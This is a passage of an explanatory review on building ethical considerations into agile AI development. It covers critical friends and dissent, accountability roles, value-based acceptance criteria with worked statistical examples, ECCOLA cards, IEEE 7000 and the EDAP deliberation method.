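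Surprisingly, women were more likely than men to share their views with senior colleagues and to feel valued, and Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to feel valued and to say that their views had influenced the product. But Ali and colleagues found that speaking out was especially risky for workers from marginalised backgrounds.

The make-up of the sample probably explains much of this. More than half of the respondents were either white men from the Global North (62) or Black women from the Global South (61), and many respondents were South African. Race and country of residence overlapped too heavily to separate their effects, and gender overlapped with both. Olson and colleagues suggest that South African workplaces may be more open to dissent because of the communal philosophy of Ubuntu and a tradition of corporate governance that gives weight to employees and communities.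 That is plausible, but they did not test it. The survey therefore does not show that a Black woman on a team in California will find it easy to object.

The survey also supports the worry about product owners. Of the 22 respondents whose teams put release deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations. The group is small, but the result fits what the ethics entrepreneurs said about launches.

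### Can an organisation appoint its own critic?

Whittle and colleagues recommend that agile teams appoint a "critical friend", but experiments on groups give some reason to doubt that appointing a critic can work. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that devil's advocates assigned to disagree with a group had less effect than people who really disagreed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from industrial disasters, take this to mean that dissent does little when it is not authentic or when the group treats it as a procedural exercise.

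One likely reason is that an objection carries little information if the critic would have objected anyway. Suppose 20% of a team's plans are seriously flawed, and a devil's advocate objects to all of those and to 90% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the chance that a plan is flawed only from 20% to about 22%. If a colleague objects to 60% of the flawed plans and only 10% of the sound ones, their objection raises the chance to 60%. A good argument can persuade people whoever makes it, but a busy team will often react to someone's worry before examining the reasons for it.

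Whittle and colleagues report that having critical friends led to discussions in their nine-month projects and, in some cases, to different decisions. Evidence of an effect on decisions is rare in this field, but this evidence is weak. They do not count the decisions or compare the teams with others that had no critical friend, and the researchers took part in the projects themselves.

A critical friend also differs from a devil's advocate in being able to appeal to values the project has agreed on. One of the projects built an anxiety tracker with about fifty autistic adults, their carers and their families. The participants wanted to share information about their anxiety without embarrassment, so the team avoided the well-known social networks and used Diaspora, which lets people use invented identities. If a developer had later proposed a mainstream network, a critical friend could have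 pointed to what the participants had asked for. That objection would have carried weight even though the critical friend had been assigned to raise objections.

Kroll and colleagues respond to the experiments by arguing that a critic's value depends on independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. A critic without these may only create the appearance of scrutiny. Their main example is the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded after launch in 1986. A few engineers had repeatedly warned that launching at temperatures below the rockets' design range raised the risk of failure. They knew the hardware and nobody had assigned them to disagree, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch.

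Challenger shows that sincere, well-informed dissent can fail when the dissenters lack power, but not that critics with power make good decisions. Researchers who study disasters see the warnings that managers wrongly ignored, but not the false alarms they rightly ignored or the useful products that an overcautious critic would have blocked. The reply to Nemeth and colleagues is therefore reasonable but largely untested. Andrew Smart of Google Research co-wrote both this paper and the study of ethics entrepreneurs, so the two are not fully independent.

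A critic needs less personal influence if managers agree in advance on what would stop a release. Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Engineers set limits on unreliability and delay new features when a service exceeds them. Senior managers can often overrule this, but the practice deliberately makes doing so difficult, and they have to account for it in a written review. For the ranking tool, the team could agree to delay the release if equally qualified carers reach the shortlist less than 90% as often as other applicants. The critic would then only have to show that the tool had missed the target, rather than convince an impatient client that the target matters.

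Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has a limit. An outage costs the company money, so its managers have their own reasons to keep to the rule. Unfair treatment of applicants may cost the company nothing, and then managers may commit themselves only under regulation or outside pressure.

Organisations could also avoid insincere dissent by appointing someone who already has doubts. For example, a developer who once took three years off to look after a parent would worry about career gaps without being told to. But if Ali and colleagues are right, the people with the strongest personal reasons to object may also risk the most by objecting, so the organisation should decide what protection and powers the critic will have before it asks for volunteers.

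### The problem of many hands

A well-known weakness of shared responsibility is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, each can believe that someone else will deal with a problem, and afterwards it is hard to say who should have.

Suppose all eight members of the ranking tool's team notice the missing branch, and each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it. The chance that at least one does is 94%. If each expects a colleague to bring it up and the individual chance drops to 5%, the chance that anyone speaks falls to 34%. One person assigned to check the data would do better than that even if they did it only half the time. These numbers are made up too, but they illustrate that adding people helps only if they don't leave the job to each other.

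Blame is just as hard to assign afterwards. If the tool turns out to reject older applicants, the data scientist can say the team accepted the proposal to drop the branch, the product owner can say nobody explained the consequences, and the recruiter can say the tool produced the list. Each is partly right. Kroll and colleagues add that some organisations treat failures as inevitable, which excuses everyone.

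Naming one responsible person, as the Australian government now advises for every AI system, solves part of this, but that person may take the blame for something she could not control. Kroll and colleagues call such people "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Elish's term, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber car under automated control killed someone its system had failed to recognise, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. An ethics officer who signs off releases without access to the test data would be in a similar position.

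Organisations can write "role-level accountability contracts", which define the limits of each role's responsibility and identify who must answer if a system misbehaves. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe these contracts in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, a collection of practices from academic and industry sources. They expect the contracts to keep ethics in developers' minds, but warn of possible stress at every level of the organisation. Both effects are predictions, because Lu and colleagues collected the practice without testing it.

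Kroll and colleagues describe a better division of labour in high-reliability organisations, which maintain good safety records even though some of their equipment is unreliable. These organisations spread safety duties widely but make it clear who is accountable for each decision. None of the studies above compares similar teams under different arrangements, so the case for combining shared duties with clear accountability rests mostly on argument. The combination does address the main objections to each arrangement alone, because many people look for problems and one person still has to respond.

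On the ranking tool, anyone could raise a concern such as the missing branch, and the product owner would have to answer it in writing before the sprint ended. A critic who did not report to the product owner could see the same test results and take an unresolved concern to a named executive, who would decide whether to release the tool or delay it.

Small companies will find this harder. Rismani and Moon note that often only large technology companies can afford to hire responsible AI specialists, while smaller ones use public guidance or pay outside consultants. Hussain and colleagues suggest that a product owner or business owner could take on the specialist's duties, which saves a salary but leaves the team without an independent critic. In a firm of eight people, the product owner may also be the founder, and even a consultant, who doesn't need a promotion from her, would depend on her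 for the next contract.

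## How can requirements and completion rules carry values?

A requirement stays on the team's list until somebody deletes it, even if the person who argued for it leaves the company. Requirements are harder to write for AI than for ordinary software because developers cannot spell out a model's behaviour in advance. They can mostly specify only how well it should perform and on which cases. In *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) mapped 126 studies published up to July 2023 and found that specifying requirements was among the most common difficulties. Most of the research dealt with the earlier work of finding out what people need and analysing it.

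### From a value to a record

In an invented example, a benefits agency receives thousands of claims, some from people about to lose their homes. Its developers build a model that flags urgent claims so that caseworkers read those first. Some claimants write in a second language, and the agency wants the model to serve them equally well. The table shows how this value develops from an idea into a test record.

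| Step | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Value | Equal treatment |
| Stakeholder concern | Claimants who write in a second language fear that the model will overlook them |
| Persona | Tomasz, 52, has an eviction notice but does not know the word "eviction" |
| User story | "As a claimant writing in a second language, I want the model to recognise that my claim is urgent, so that I get help as quickly as anyone else" |
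| Acceptance criterion | The shares of urgent claims that the model misses in the two groups differ by at most 3 percentage points |
| Definition of Done | Every new version of the model passes this test before release |
| Test | Caseworkers pick out the urgent claims from a sample of past ones, and a tester counts how many the model misses in each group |
| Record | Model version, sample, result, decision, and who made it |

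A persona is a fictional person who stands for a group of users. Personas are useful here because the model's users are caseworkers, and a team that wrote stories only for users would never write one for a claimant like Tomasz. But if the developers have not spoken to any claimants, Tomasz is just their guess.

Eleven of the practitioners whom Hussain and colleagues interviewed wanted to put values into user stories. One delivery lead's reason was that a story is "the piece of work that gets done". The researchers recommend stating the value in the "so that" part of the story. An analyst gave the example of a user who wants to share the system with trusted advisers "so that I feel empowered".

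Teams test what the software does but rarely test the "so that" part of the story. A developer could build the sharing function, close the story and never learn whether anyone felt empowered. So the value also has to appear in the acceptance criterion, in a form someone can check.

An acceptance criterion belongs to one story, and the team has little reason to revisit it once that story is closed. But a model that passes in March may fail in June, after the team has retrained it on newer claims. A test that the team must repeat belongs in the Definition of Done, which applies to all later work. The Definition of Done can also include legal items, such as a completed privacy assessment.

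In their catalogue of practices, Lu and colleagues describe acceptance tests for ethical requirements as a contract between the customer and the development team. They recommend recording who fixed each problem and how, and suggest a lead tester for each ethical principle. The customer here is the agency, though, not Tomasz.

### When does the model pass?

The tester runs the model on 1,200 past claims that caseworkers have judged urgent. The model misses 60 of the 1,000 claims from native speakers (6%) and 26 of the 200 from other claimants (13%). The gap of 7 percentage points exceeds the agreed limit of 3, so the model seems to have failed.

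But 200 claims is a small sample, and another 200 would give a somewhat different result. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 200) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap, which here means from about 2 to 12 points. The true gap could plausibly be within the limit, or four times the limit. Whether the model passes depends on a rule that the acceptance criterion left out:

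- If the model fails whenever the measured gap is above 3 points, it fails, because 7 is more than 3.
- If it fails only when the whole interval is above 3 points, it passes, because the interval starts at about 2.
- If it passes only when the whole interval is below 3 points, it fails, because the interval ends at about 12.

If a team chooses the rule after seeing the data, it knows what result each rule would give, so choosing the rule also decides the result. A product owner with a deadline could sincerely argue for the second rule, since the data do not prove that the model breaks the limit.

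The second rule also rewards teams for testing less. With 400 claims from second-language claimants and the same miss rates, the interval would run from about 3.4 to 10.6 points and the model would fail. With only 100 claims, it would run from about 0 to 14 points and the model would pass easily.

The third rule has the opposite problem, because a fair model can fail it for lack of data. Suppose the model really misses 6% of urgent claims in both groups. With 1,000 claims from native speakers, the team would need about 970 from other claimants to have an 80% chance of passing, and a small agency might take years to collect that many.

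Under the first rule, repeating the test makes a model more likely to pass by luck. If the true gap is 5 points, the model has roughly a 20% chance of passing by luck with samples of the original size. If the team draws a fresh sample after each failure and makes up to five attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about two in three, although nobody has improved the model.

Before anyone sees a result, the team should therefore write down the sample size for each group, the decision rule and what happens after a failure. Choosing a rule means choosing between values. The third rule makes sense if missing an urgent claim is much worse than delaying a release. But if caseworkers without the model miss even more urgent claims from people like Tomasz, a delay harms the people the test should protect.

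### An energy limit

An environmental value can go through the same steps. The agency might require that the model use no more than 20 watt-hours (also an invented figure) to process 1,000 claims, about as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in two hours. No user asks for such a limit, so it fits awkwardly into a user story. The team could put it directly into the Definition of Done instead.

The team has to specify in the criterion which hardware and which claims it uses for the test, whether the server's idle power counts, and how it measures energy. Common software tools can be off by up to 40%, so a model estimated to use 15 watt-hours may still exceed a limit of 20. The team needs a physical meter or a wider margin below the limit.

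An energy limit per 1,000 predictions does not cap total consumption. If the agency uses the model on ten times as many claims, its energy use rises about tenfold while every test still passes. The limit also excludes the energy used in training, which needs a separate limit.

The two criteria may also conflict, because a smaller model saves energy but may miss more claims that are worded unusually. According to Lu and colleagues, developers usually handle such conflicts by following one principle and overriding the others. Written limits do not prevent this, but they let a reviewer see how many missed claims the team accepted and how much energy it saved in return.

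### ECCOLA and ethical user stories

None of this helps a team that has not thought of second-language claimants. Researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland designed a deck of 21 cards to prompt teams to consider such issues (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2020, *ECCOLA*). The cards cover eight themes: analysis, transparency, data, agency and oversight, safety and security, fairness, wellbeing, and accountability. Each card contains an explanation of why an issue matters, questions about it and a practical example. One question on the communication card is whether users learn that they are dealing with an AI system.

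At the start of a sprint, the team picks the cards that seem relevant. It keeps them at hand during the work and checks at the end whether it did what it had planned. The cards don't provide answers, and a team can leave out any of them.

Antikainen, Agbese and colleagues (2021), in *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA*, propose a way to make that choice less arbitrary. Everyone with an interest in the product gets 21 tokens to distribute among the cards, and those with the most tokens get priority. With ten participants, the average card receives ten tokens, so a claimants' representative who put all 21 on one fairness card would lift it well above average. The researchers have not tested the idea, and it would help claimants only if someone invited them to take part.

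In *Making ethics practical*, Halme, Jantunen and colleagues (2024) advise teams to discuss the cards, make notes and turn the notes into ethical user stories with acceptance criteria. Each story has an "ethical reference", which names the card or principle behind it. A reviewer can then trace a requirement back to the reason for it, or find a principle that has no requirement.

The evidence for the cards comes mostly from their designers and their students. Over several weeks, 27 student teams used three successive versions of them while developing ideas for autonomous shipping. Vakkuri and colleagues report that the students' notes showed ethical analysis and that teams changed their ideas as a result. However, these were course projects, and there was no comparison group. The students also found the method cumbersome and ignored the prescribed process, so the designers made the cards easier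 to use separately.

Outside the classroom, two members of a blockchain project tried an adapted deck and used about six cards per cycle. Eight researchers tried another version on made-up systems at a conference workshop. In an earlier, less encouraging trial, the group required students to use an ethics procedure from business, and the students' commitment quickly faded once the procedure was no longer compulsory.

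The best-designed evaluation compared 15 student teams on a six-week project for a real company. Nine teams received four ECCOLA cards, and six received cards that explained user stories without mentioning ethics. The teams wrote 298 user stories. The researchers classed 61% of the ECCOLA teams' stories as centred on people rather than technology, compared with 31% in the comparison group. The ECCOLA teams' stories also scored somewhat higher on a standard quality checklist (61% versus 53%).

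However, security came up in 15% of the stories in both groups, even though one of the four ECCOLA cards was about security. The ECCOLA teams also had more experience with agile methods, which could explain their better-written stories. Each team wrote about 20 stories, so the comparison rests on 15 teams rather than 298 independent cases. Some of the people who judged the results had helped develop ECCOLA.

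In a follow-up by Halme and colleagues, 27 of these students, working individually, wrote 137 stories. Evaluators counted 54 as ethical because they dealt with something on the ECCOLA cards, so a story about a value missing from the cards would not have counted. The students reported spending an average of 18 minutes per story, and ethical stories did not seem to take longer than others. This is useful for a manager worried about time, but the figure leaves out the discussion beforehand.

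The evidence for other card decks is no stronger. The RE4AI guide has 26 cards that link ethical principles to prompts for user stories, and its evidence is a survey in which 40 computing students found it practical. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) reports this survey but uses language models to draft the ethical requirements instead.

### The port terminal

The main industrial trial took place in a Finnish research project on digital port terminals, with ten industrial partners and five research institutes. Fifty-one people took part in three online workshops and wrote 367 notes about ethical concerns. Eight researchers then turned the notes into 254 user stories.

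*Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (Halme, Agbese and colleagues, 2021) describes how 193 notes became 125 user stories in the part of the project that dealt with passengers. Some notes were too vague to use, and the story writers found the work hard because they did not know the setting. One writer felt the process was unfinished because experts from the project's partners still had to validate the stories.

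The stories vary in quality. In one of the better ones, a passenger wants the system not to store data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal it. A tester can check its acceptance criterion, which requires the system to anonymise or destroy identifying data within the legal time frame.

In another user story, a data analyst wants to know that purchased data are not biased. The acceptance criterion is that the team documents and logs its data sources. A team could meet this criterion with badly biased data if it documented and logged the sources.

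A third story is about a security officer who wants AI to find a certain face, so that staff can stop that person in the terminal. Its acceptance criterion requires a system that can search surveillance video using a photo. The researchers filed the story under transparency because it came from the card on traceability. Finding a suspect may be a legitimate aim, but the requirement would also subject every other passenger to facial recognition, and the story does not mention them. The story format records who wanted a requirement, but it does not establish whether the requirement should exist.

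The choice of cards also shaped the result, and a team that picks its own cards can easily leave out values it was already neglecting. For the passenger system, the people in charge chose cards on traceability, privacy, security, safety and auditability, but none from the fairness or wellbeing themes, although the project aimed to cut emissions and the paper warns that AI has treated people unfairly by ethnicity and gender.

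Nobody knows whether these stories changed the terminals. Halme and colleagues say they have no data on implementation for this phase and assume that well-written stories are more likely to get built. The trial shows that workshops can produce a long list of requirements, which is evidence that participants paid attention to values, but not yet that the system reflects them.

### Fairness checklists and IEEE 7000

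A fairness checklist is more prescriptive than a deck of cards, because it lists what a team should do at each stage. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, developed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. It covers a system from the first idea to launch and later changes. The practitioners thought a checklist could support people who were already raising fairness on their own, but only if it fitted the way their teams worked. They also worried that colleagues would treat it as box-ticking.

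A general checklist still leaves much of the work to the team. If an item requires the benefits agency to compare error rates between groups, the team still has to work out that it should compare language groups. For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners about adapting the checklist to their own products. Adapting it created extra work, and it was not always clear who was responsible for that work. Neither study measured whether teams with a checklist built fairer systems.

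IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, starts earlier and asks for much more. Its drafting began in 2016 and took five years. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, present it as a single process that combines innovation management, risk management and software engineering. Its main stages are these:

1. The organisation describes how the system would operate, in what setting, and whom it would affect directly or indirectly.
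2. It works out with stakeholders which values are at stake and ranks them.
3. It turns the most important values into ethical requirements, and those into requirements for the system.
4. It looks for risks to each requirement and designs controls against them.

Throughout, the organisation keeps records that let others see how it reached its decisions.

Ethical theories guide the second stage, so that people do not just list the first values that come to mind. For the benefits model, a utilitarian would ask about the harm from missed claims. A virtue ethicist might ask whether caseworkers will stop reading carefully once they rely on the flags. Someone who thinks in terms of duties might ask whether the state owes every claimant a hearing by a human. The acceptance criterion in the example covers only the first question.

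The evidence again comes from the approach's own developers. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) illustrates the method with a telemedicine start-up, one of four case studies they carried out to test it. The paper also sets out 14 methodological requirements and 20 recommendations for companies. A team of eight planning two weeks at a time may find this too much, but an agency that decides who gets help with rent has good reason to do at least the first two stages before its first sprint.

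### Values that do not fit into numbers

Lu and colleagues advise teams to revise or remove any ethical requirement that nobody can verify, but they concede that some values, such as human-centred ones, are hard to validate with numbers. This is worrying because teams that follow the advice may remove first the values that are hardest to measure. For example, a team could delete "Treat claimants with dignity", which has no obvious test, and keep the limit on error rates.

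The team could use a proxy, such as the share of claimants who rate the agency's letters as respectful. But people who are used to poor treatment may give good ratings to a letter that is only less rude than the last one. Autonomy is similarly hard to measure. The agency can count how many claimants click "I agree", but a click is weak evidence that they understood the choice or could safely have refused.

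Even a good measure can mislead once a team works to it. Suppose the benefits team cannot get the miss rate for second-language claimants below 13%. It can still meet the 3-point limit by making the model worse for native speakers, so that it misses 10% of their urgent claims instead of 6%. The model would then pass the test, but Tomasz would be no better off and another 40 of every 1,000 urgent claims from native speakers would go unnoticed.

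The team can block this with a second limit, on the total share of missed claims. But the easiest way to meet both limits is to flag nearly every claim as urgent, which makes the flags useless, so the team needs a third limit, on false alarms. Each limit closes a loophole, but the team now spends its time on three numbers and may never ask whether a person in crisis can reach a human being. Vakkuri and colleagues avoid scores for a related reason, arguing that there is no benchmark for when a system is ethical enough and that ethical issues depend on the situation.

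However, a requirement can be testable without a number if it demands a procedure. The agency's Definition of Done could require that before each release, six claimants, at least three of them writing in a second language, read the model's letters and try to challenge a decision. The team would answer each objection in writing, and a named manager would decide on any that remain. An auditor could check whether the review took place, who attended and what the team replied. Nobody has to define dignity as a percentage, because the people the agency might treat without dignity are the ones judging it.

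Teams can game procedures as well. They can invite agreeable reviewers, hold the review the day before release or acknowledge every objection without addressing it. The requirement should therefore specify when the review happens, who chooses the reviewers and who can delay the release based on the review.

A procedure also cannot replace the error rates. Six claimants would never notice that the model misses 13% of urgent claims in one group and 6% in another, because each knows little beyond their own case. They might notice at once that the letter gives no telephone number, which comparing error rates would not reveal. The objection is strong against teams that rely on thresholds alone, but it is not a reason to leave values out of the requirements.

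A review like this takes days to organise, so a team with two-week sprints cannot hold one for every user story. It could hold one before each major release and whenever the letters or the appeal process change.

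## Can sprint meetings make room for ethical reflection?

Scrum teams already meet often enough to discuss smaller questions about values as they arise. The team building the ranking tool held about a dozen meetings in its two-week sprint. The proposal to drop a branch from the training data came up in one of them, but nobody discussed it. Adding a question about values to an existing meeting is an obvious thing to try because it needs no new role and almost no budget.

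### What each meeting can settle

*Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka, 2024) adapts Scrum to protect groups that AI often harms. The table combines some of its ideas with suggestions from the practitioners whom Hussain and colleagues interviewed, and applies them to the ranking tool. Sprint 0 is a preparatory phase before the first regular sprint. The values conversation is a separate meeting that some of the practitioners proposed.

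| Meeting | Question | Who must be there | Record | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint 0 | Who could lose out if the tool works as planned? | Client, product owner, developers, applicants | Affected groups and the values at stake | Problems in data that nobody has opened yet |
| Sprint planning | Which items on the list affect carers, and how? | Product owner, developers | A task or an acceptance criterion | Whether to rank people at all |
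| Stand-up | Did anyone change what data the tool uses or ignores? | Developers | Who will follow this up, and when | The issue itself |
| Sprint review | How does this version treat people with career gaps? | Client, applicants | Objections and replies | Patterns too faint to see in a demonstration |
| Retrospective | What did we decide without discussing it? | Whole team | One change to how the team works | Harm that a released version has already done |
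| SAFe quarterly planning | What will all the teams' plans add up to? | All teams, business owners | An objective with a named owner | Details of any one model |
| Values conversation | What has the tool done to you, and what should change? | Applicants, recruiters, developers, a manager | Ranked concerns with replies | Conflicts that only senior managers can resolve |

Changing direction is easiest in Sprint 0, because nobody has built anything yet, but the team also knows least then. Nobody could have discussed the missing branch at that stage, because the data scientist found the gap only after working with the data.

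The practitioners disagreed about stand-ups. An analyst wanted to ask how each day's work upheld a chosen value, while a developer expected people to ignore a question they heard every morning. Hundt and colleagues suggest that each person spend a minute on something they have learned about the people a product may affect. In a team of eight, this would take eight of the stand-up's fifteen minutes. Over ten stand-ups it would take 80 minutes, enough time to hold one proper discussion per sprint and invite applicants to it. Stand-ups are probably better for flagging a concern than for discussing it.

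Hundt and colleagues propose that teams use planning meetings and retrospectives to ask how their work affects particular groups, defined for instance by age, race or disability. If a team thinks the work won't affect a group, it should assume that it has missed something and make finding out a priority task. The rule is useful because it's easy to say "it won't affect them" without checking. But the paper lists eight such characteristics and also asks teams to consider combinations. The eight characteristics and their 28 pairs make 36 questions, which no team can investigate in two weeks, so teams will have to choose and may choose the easy ones.

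One practitioner considered retrospectives the best place to discuss values, along with Inspect and Adapt, a similar SAFe meeting, because people use these meetings to reflect on how they work. However, neither the client nor the applicants normally attend, so a team that has never thought about carers will probably not start there.

SAFe's quarterly planning brings together people from different teams who might otherwise never discuss their work with each other. A developer wanted the teams to include values in the objectives they set at these events, but they would have to find time to discuss values alongside dependencies and deadlines.

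A separate values conversation would avoid that competition. The manager who suggested inviting users said these are values "you need to hear from real people". But a separate meeting is easy to cancel, especially where practitioners already resent how many meetings they have. Its conclusions also have no effect until somebody adds them to the backlog.

### How EDAP works

A team that puts an ethical question on the agenda still has to work out how to answer it. Ethical Deliberation in Agile Software Processes (EDAP), a method developed by philosophers and software engineers in Munich, is meant to help with this.

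In *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) first limit what a team has to deliberate about. Their main example is a robot that cares for elderly people. Society decides whether robots should do such work, and a company decides whether to build one and how to make money from it. A project team then decides what the robot should be able to do. The developers decide only how to build those features, but they still have real choices, such as whether a robot that needs to see also stores the images.

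The deliberation itself has three steps:

1. **Descriptive ethics.** The team identifies the values at stake, including its own, the company's and society's. Published codes are useful here as a source of ideas.
2. **Normative ethics.** The team judges those values and the features that would serve them. It asks whether it would want the feature in all similar situations, whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and which attitudes the feature would encourage or undermine. Then it asks how the answers fit into a desirable way of life.
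3. **Applied ethics.** The team reaches a decision about this particular product that it can actually build.

In the first step, the team lists how the robot's camera would affect different values. The camera helps the robot notice a fall and call an ambulance, which supports wellbeing and lets people live independently for longer. It also threatens privacy, since people may not want the robot to film them naked or record where they keep their valuables. This list doesn't settle whether to install the camera, so in the second step the team has to judge how much privacy to give up for how much safety, and in which situations. In the third, it might decide to blur the images, record only when there is a medical need, and let only doctors see the recordings.

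According to Gogoll and colleagues, a code of conduct cannot replace the second step. Most codes name both privacy and transparency, but beyond a certain point more of one means less of the other, and the codes do not specify the right balance. That balance depends on the case. Many people would accept an app that tracks professional athletes to prevent doping, but not a navigation app that tracks holidaymakers in the same way. Because a code contains so many values, developers can also pick whichever one supports what they already wanted to do, or wait until the product is finished and then see which values fit.

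Gogoll and colleagues also doubt that companies can hand these decisions to specialists. They cite Google's handling of requests to remove search results under the EU's "right to be forgotten". In at least some cases, an engineer who flagged a request as a bug effectively made the final decision, without a last review by the legal team.

These arguments show that a code is not enough, but they don't show that deliberation works better. A team can cherry-pick during deliberation too. The tests in the second step may disagree, and EDAP does not rank them, so a team that wants the camera can emphasise its benefits and pass quickly over the attitudes the camera encourages. A code also has an advantage when it contains a clear ban, such as one on selling footage of patients, because the team doesn't need to deliberate about it.

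In *Ethische Deliberation für agile Softwareprozesse*, Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues designed EDAP to produce a concise record of the team's reasoning that outsiders can check. This record may be EDAP's best protection against cherry-picking, because an outsider could notice that the team had skipped a test, provided the company lets anyone outside the team see it.

There is little evidence on how EDAP works in practice. In *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* (2023), 12 master's students used it in agile teams during a three-month course. The researchers found it effective at getting the students to reflect on their projects, so the finding is about what the students paid attention to. The researchers had also told them to use it and made sure they had enough time, which a company may not do. In *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), the trial before ECCOLA, student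 teams also found group discussion effective, but their commitment did not last.

### What EDAP takes for granted

Hundt and colleagues argue that EDAP assumes abilities that most organisations lack. One of them, Severin Kacianka, helped develop EDAP, so the criticism is partly of his own work. They say it assumes that organisations can keep to their own most basic priorities, that power plays no part because everyone involved is an "ideal actor", and that every problem has a technical solution.

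To illustrate the first assumption, they imagine a self-driving car company that ranks not killing people above making a profit. Under pressure, such a company may reverse the order. The care robot's developers could face the same problem. Suppose they conclude that the camera must stay off in the bathroom, but the sales department has already promised customers that the robot will detect falls there. The camera will probably stay on, even if the team reasoned well at every step.

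The criticism about technical solutions is less convincing. Gogoll and colleagues say that some questions, such as whether people should live alone with a robot, are not technical, and they leave these to management. They also say that a developer who spots a neglected question like this has a duty to raise it. But leaving such questions to managers makes the other two criticisms more serious, because EDAP then depends on managers to deal honestly with everything it leaves out.

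The EDAP project ended in December 2025, and its developers now seem to accept much of this. *Ethics in agile software development (EDAP)*, the project's page at the Bavarian research institute bidt, describes the stages as identifying ethical issues, weighing them and embedding solutions. It adds that good will is not enough and that organisations must also provide time, responsibility, spaces for communication and suitable processes.

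Hundt and colleagues would go further and give outsiders votes. In one version of their proposal, users and other affected people hold half the seats plus one on a project's governing committee, which meets about once a sprint. More than a third of the votes can pause a project, more than half can stop it, and more than two-thirds can wind it down. Where safety is at stake, one person can order a pause. On a committee of ten, the six outside members could stop the project alone but would need one insider's vote to wind it down.

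This proposal deals with power much more directly than EDAP does. But few companies would accept it voluntarily, and Hundt and colleagues concede that powerful people could still override the process. The researchers asked experts for feedback on it, which is much weaker evidence than a trial.

### Does agile development suit ethics at all?

Supporters of ethical agile development point to its frequent feedback. If the ranking tool's team shows each version to applicants, it can fix a problem within weeks instead of waiting for next year's release. Autonomy also helps, because an agile team often receives a problem rather than a detailed specification. Gogoll and colleagues describe a team that has to keep birds off a property. It could install spikes, bring in a falcon, play high-pitched noises or catch the birds and release them elsewhere. These options differ ethically, and the team is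 free to choose the kindest. Regular meetings also give the team a chance to compare them.

Hussain and colleagues were broadly optimistic for similar reasons, but they ended their paper by asking whether agile's core principles might make it harder for people to recognise values.

One reason to think so is that small increments can hide where a product is heading. Suppose the ranking tool at first only sorts applications. Four sprints later it hides the bottom half unless the recruiter clicks a button, and four sprints after that it sends those applicants a rejection email. Each change is small and saves the recruiter time, but together they turn a sorting tool into one that rejects people, without anyone having decided to build one.

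Testing every increment does not necessarily prevent a gradual decline. If the test allows each version to shortlist carers up to 1 percentage point less often than the previous version, the rate can fall by 10 points in ten sprints while every version passes. To catch this, the team would also have to compare each version with the first one.

Another objection is speed. Gogoll (2026) argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that short cycles keep attention on what the team can ship now. The paper cites Olsson and Väänänen (2021), who argue that agile's structure discourages teams from stepping back to examine their basic assumptions and their effects on society. This is plausible, but teams that plan everything in advance have deadlines too. Whether people use the time they have to reflect also depends partly on what their managers reward. Neither side relies on a comparison between agile teams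 and others.

### The ethical knowledge gap

The main objection from Gogoll, who also helped develop EDAP, is that developers may not see a technical choice as an ethical one, however many meetings they attend. Suppose a developer knows that a cache, a temporary store that makes a system faster, keeps people's data for 72 hours after they ask the company to delete it. The developer sees this, accurately, as a trade-off between speed and storage costs. Because that description seems complete, the developer has no reason to bring up privacy in the retrospective. Gogoll suggests that experience could make this worse by strengthening the habit of seeing such choices as purely technical, but notes that nobody has shown this.

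The paper calls the result an "ethical knowledge gap" and attributes it to three causes, which it illustrates with an invented insurance company. First, knowledge is spread across the organisation. A data engineer knows that the company's risk score uses neighbourhood data that closely track race and income, while the actuaries know that the score sets the price of health insurance. Second, the engineer lacks the concepts to connect these facts and sees the neighbourhood data simply as a way to improve predictions. Third, colleagues may not take an engineer seriously on ethics. If the engineer objects, they may ask for a statistical test, pass the matter to the lawyers, or reply that the actuaries decide how to use the model.

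Gogoll measures the gap for a single decision as

G = 1 − U / R.

R is the number of ethically important connections between a technical fact and a fact about how people use the system. U is the number of those connections that the organisation acts on. In Gogoll's example, a decision involves ten such connections. For six of them, somebody in the organisation knows both facts. People recognise three of the six as ethically important, and only one shapes the decision, so the gap is 1 − U/R = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

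These numbers are invented, and a real organisation could not calculate its gap, because R includes connections that nobody has noticed. The formula is still useful for checking the paper's claim that removing one cause and leaving the others "produces no net improvement". Suppose training helps people recognise all six connections, and the organisation still acts on a third of what they recognise. Two connections now shape the decision instead of one, and the gap falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so a single measure can help. Gogoll is right that it cannot close the gap, because even an organisation that acted on all six would miss the four for which nobody knows both facts.

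Meetings can reduce that last number. When the product owner explains who uses the system and the developer explains what the cache does, both know both facts. But the developer has to think of mentioning the cache. As Gogoll points out, asking developers to report anything with ethical implications assumes they already have the knowledge the organisation is trying to collect. The organisation would probably do better to ask for plain facts, such as what data the system keeps, ignores or guesses, and let people who know the users judge which facts matter. The data scientist, for example, could easily have said that the system ignores one branch.

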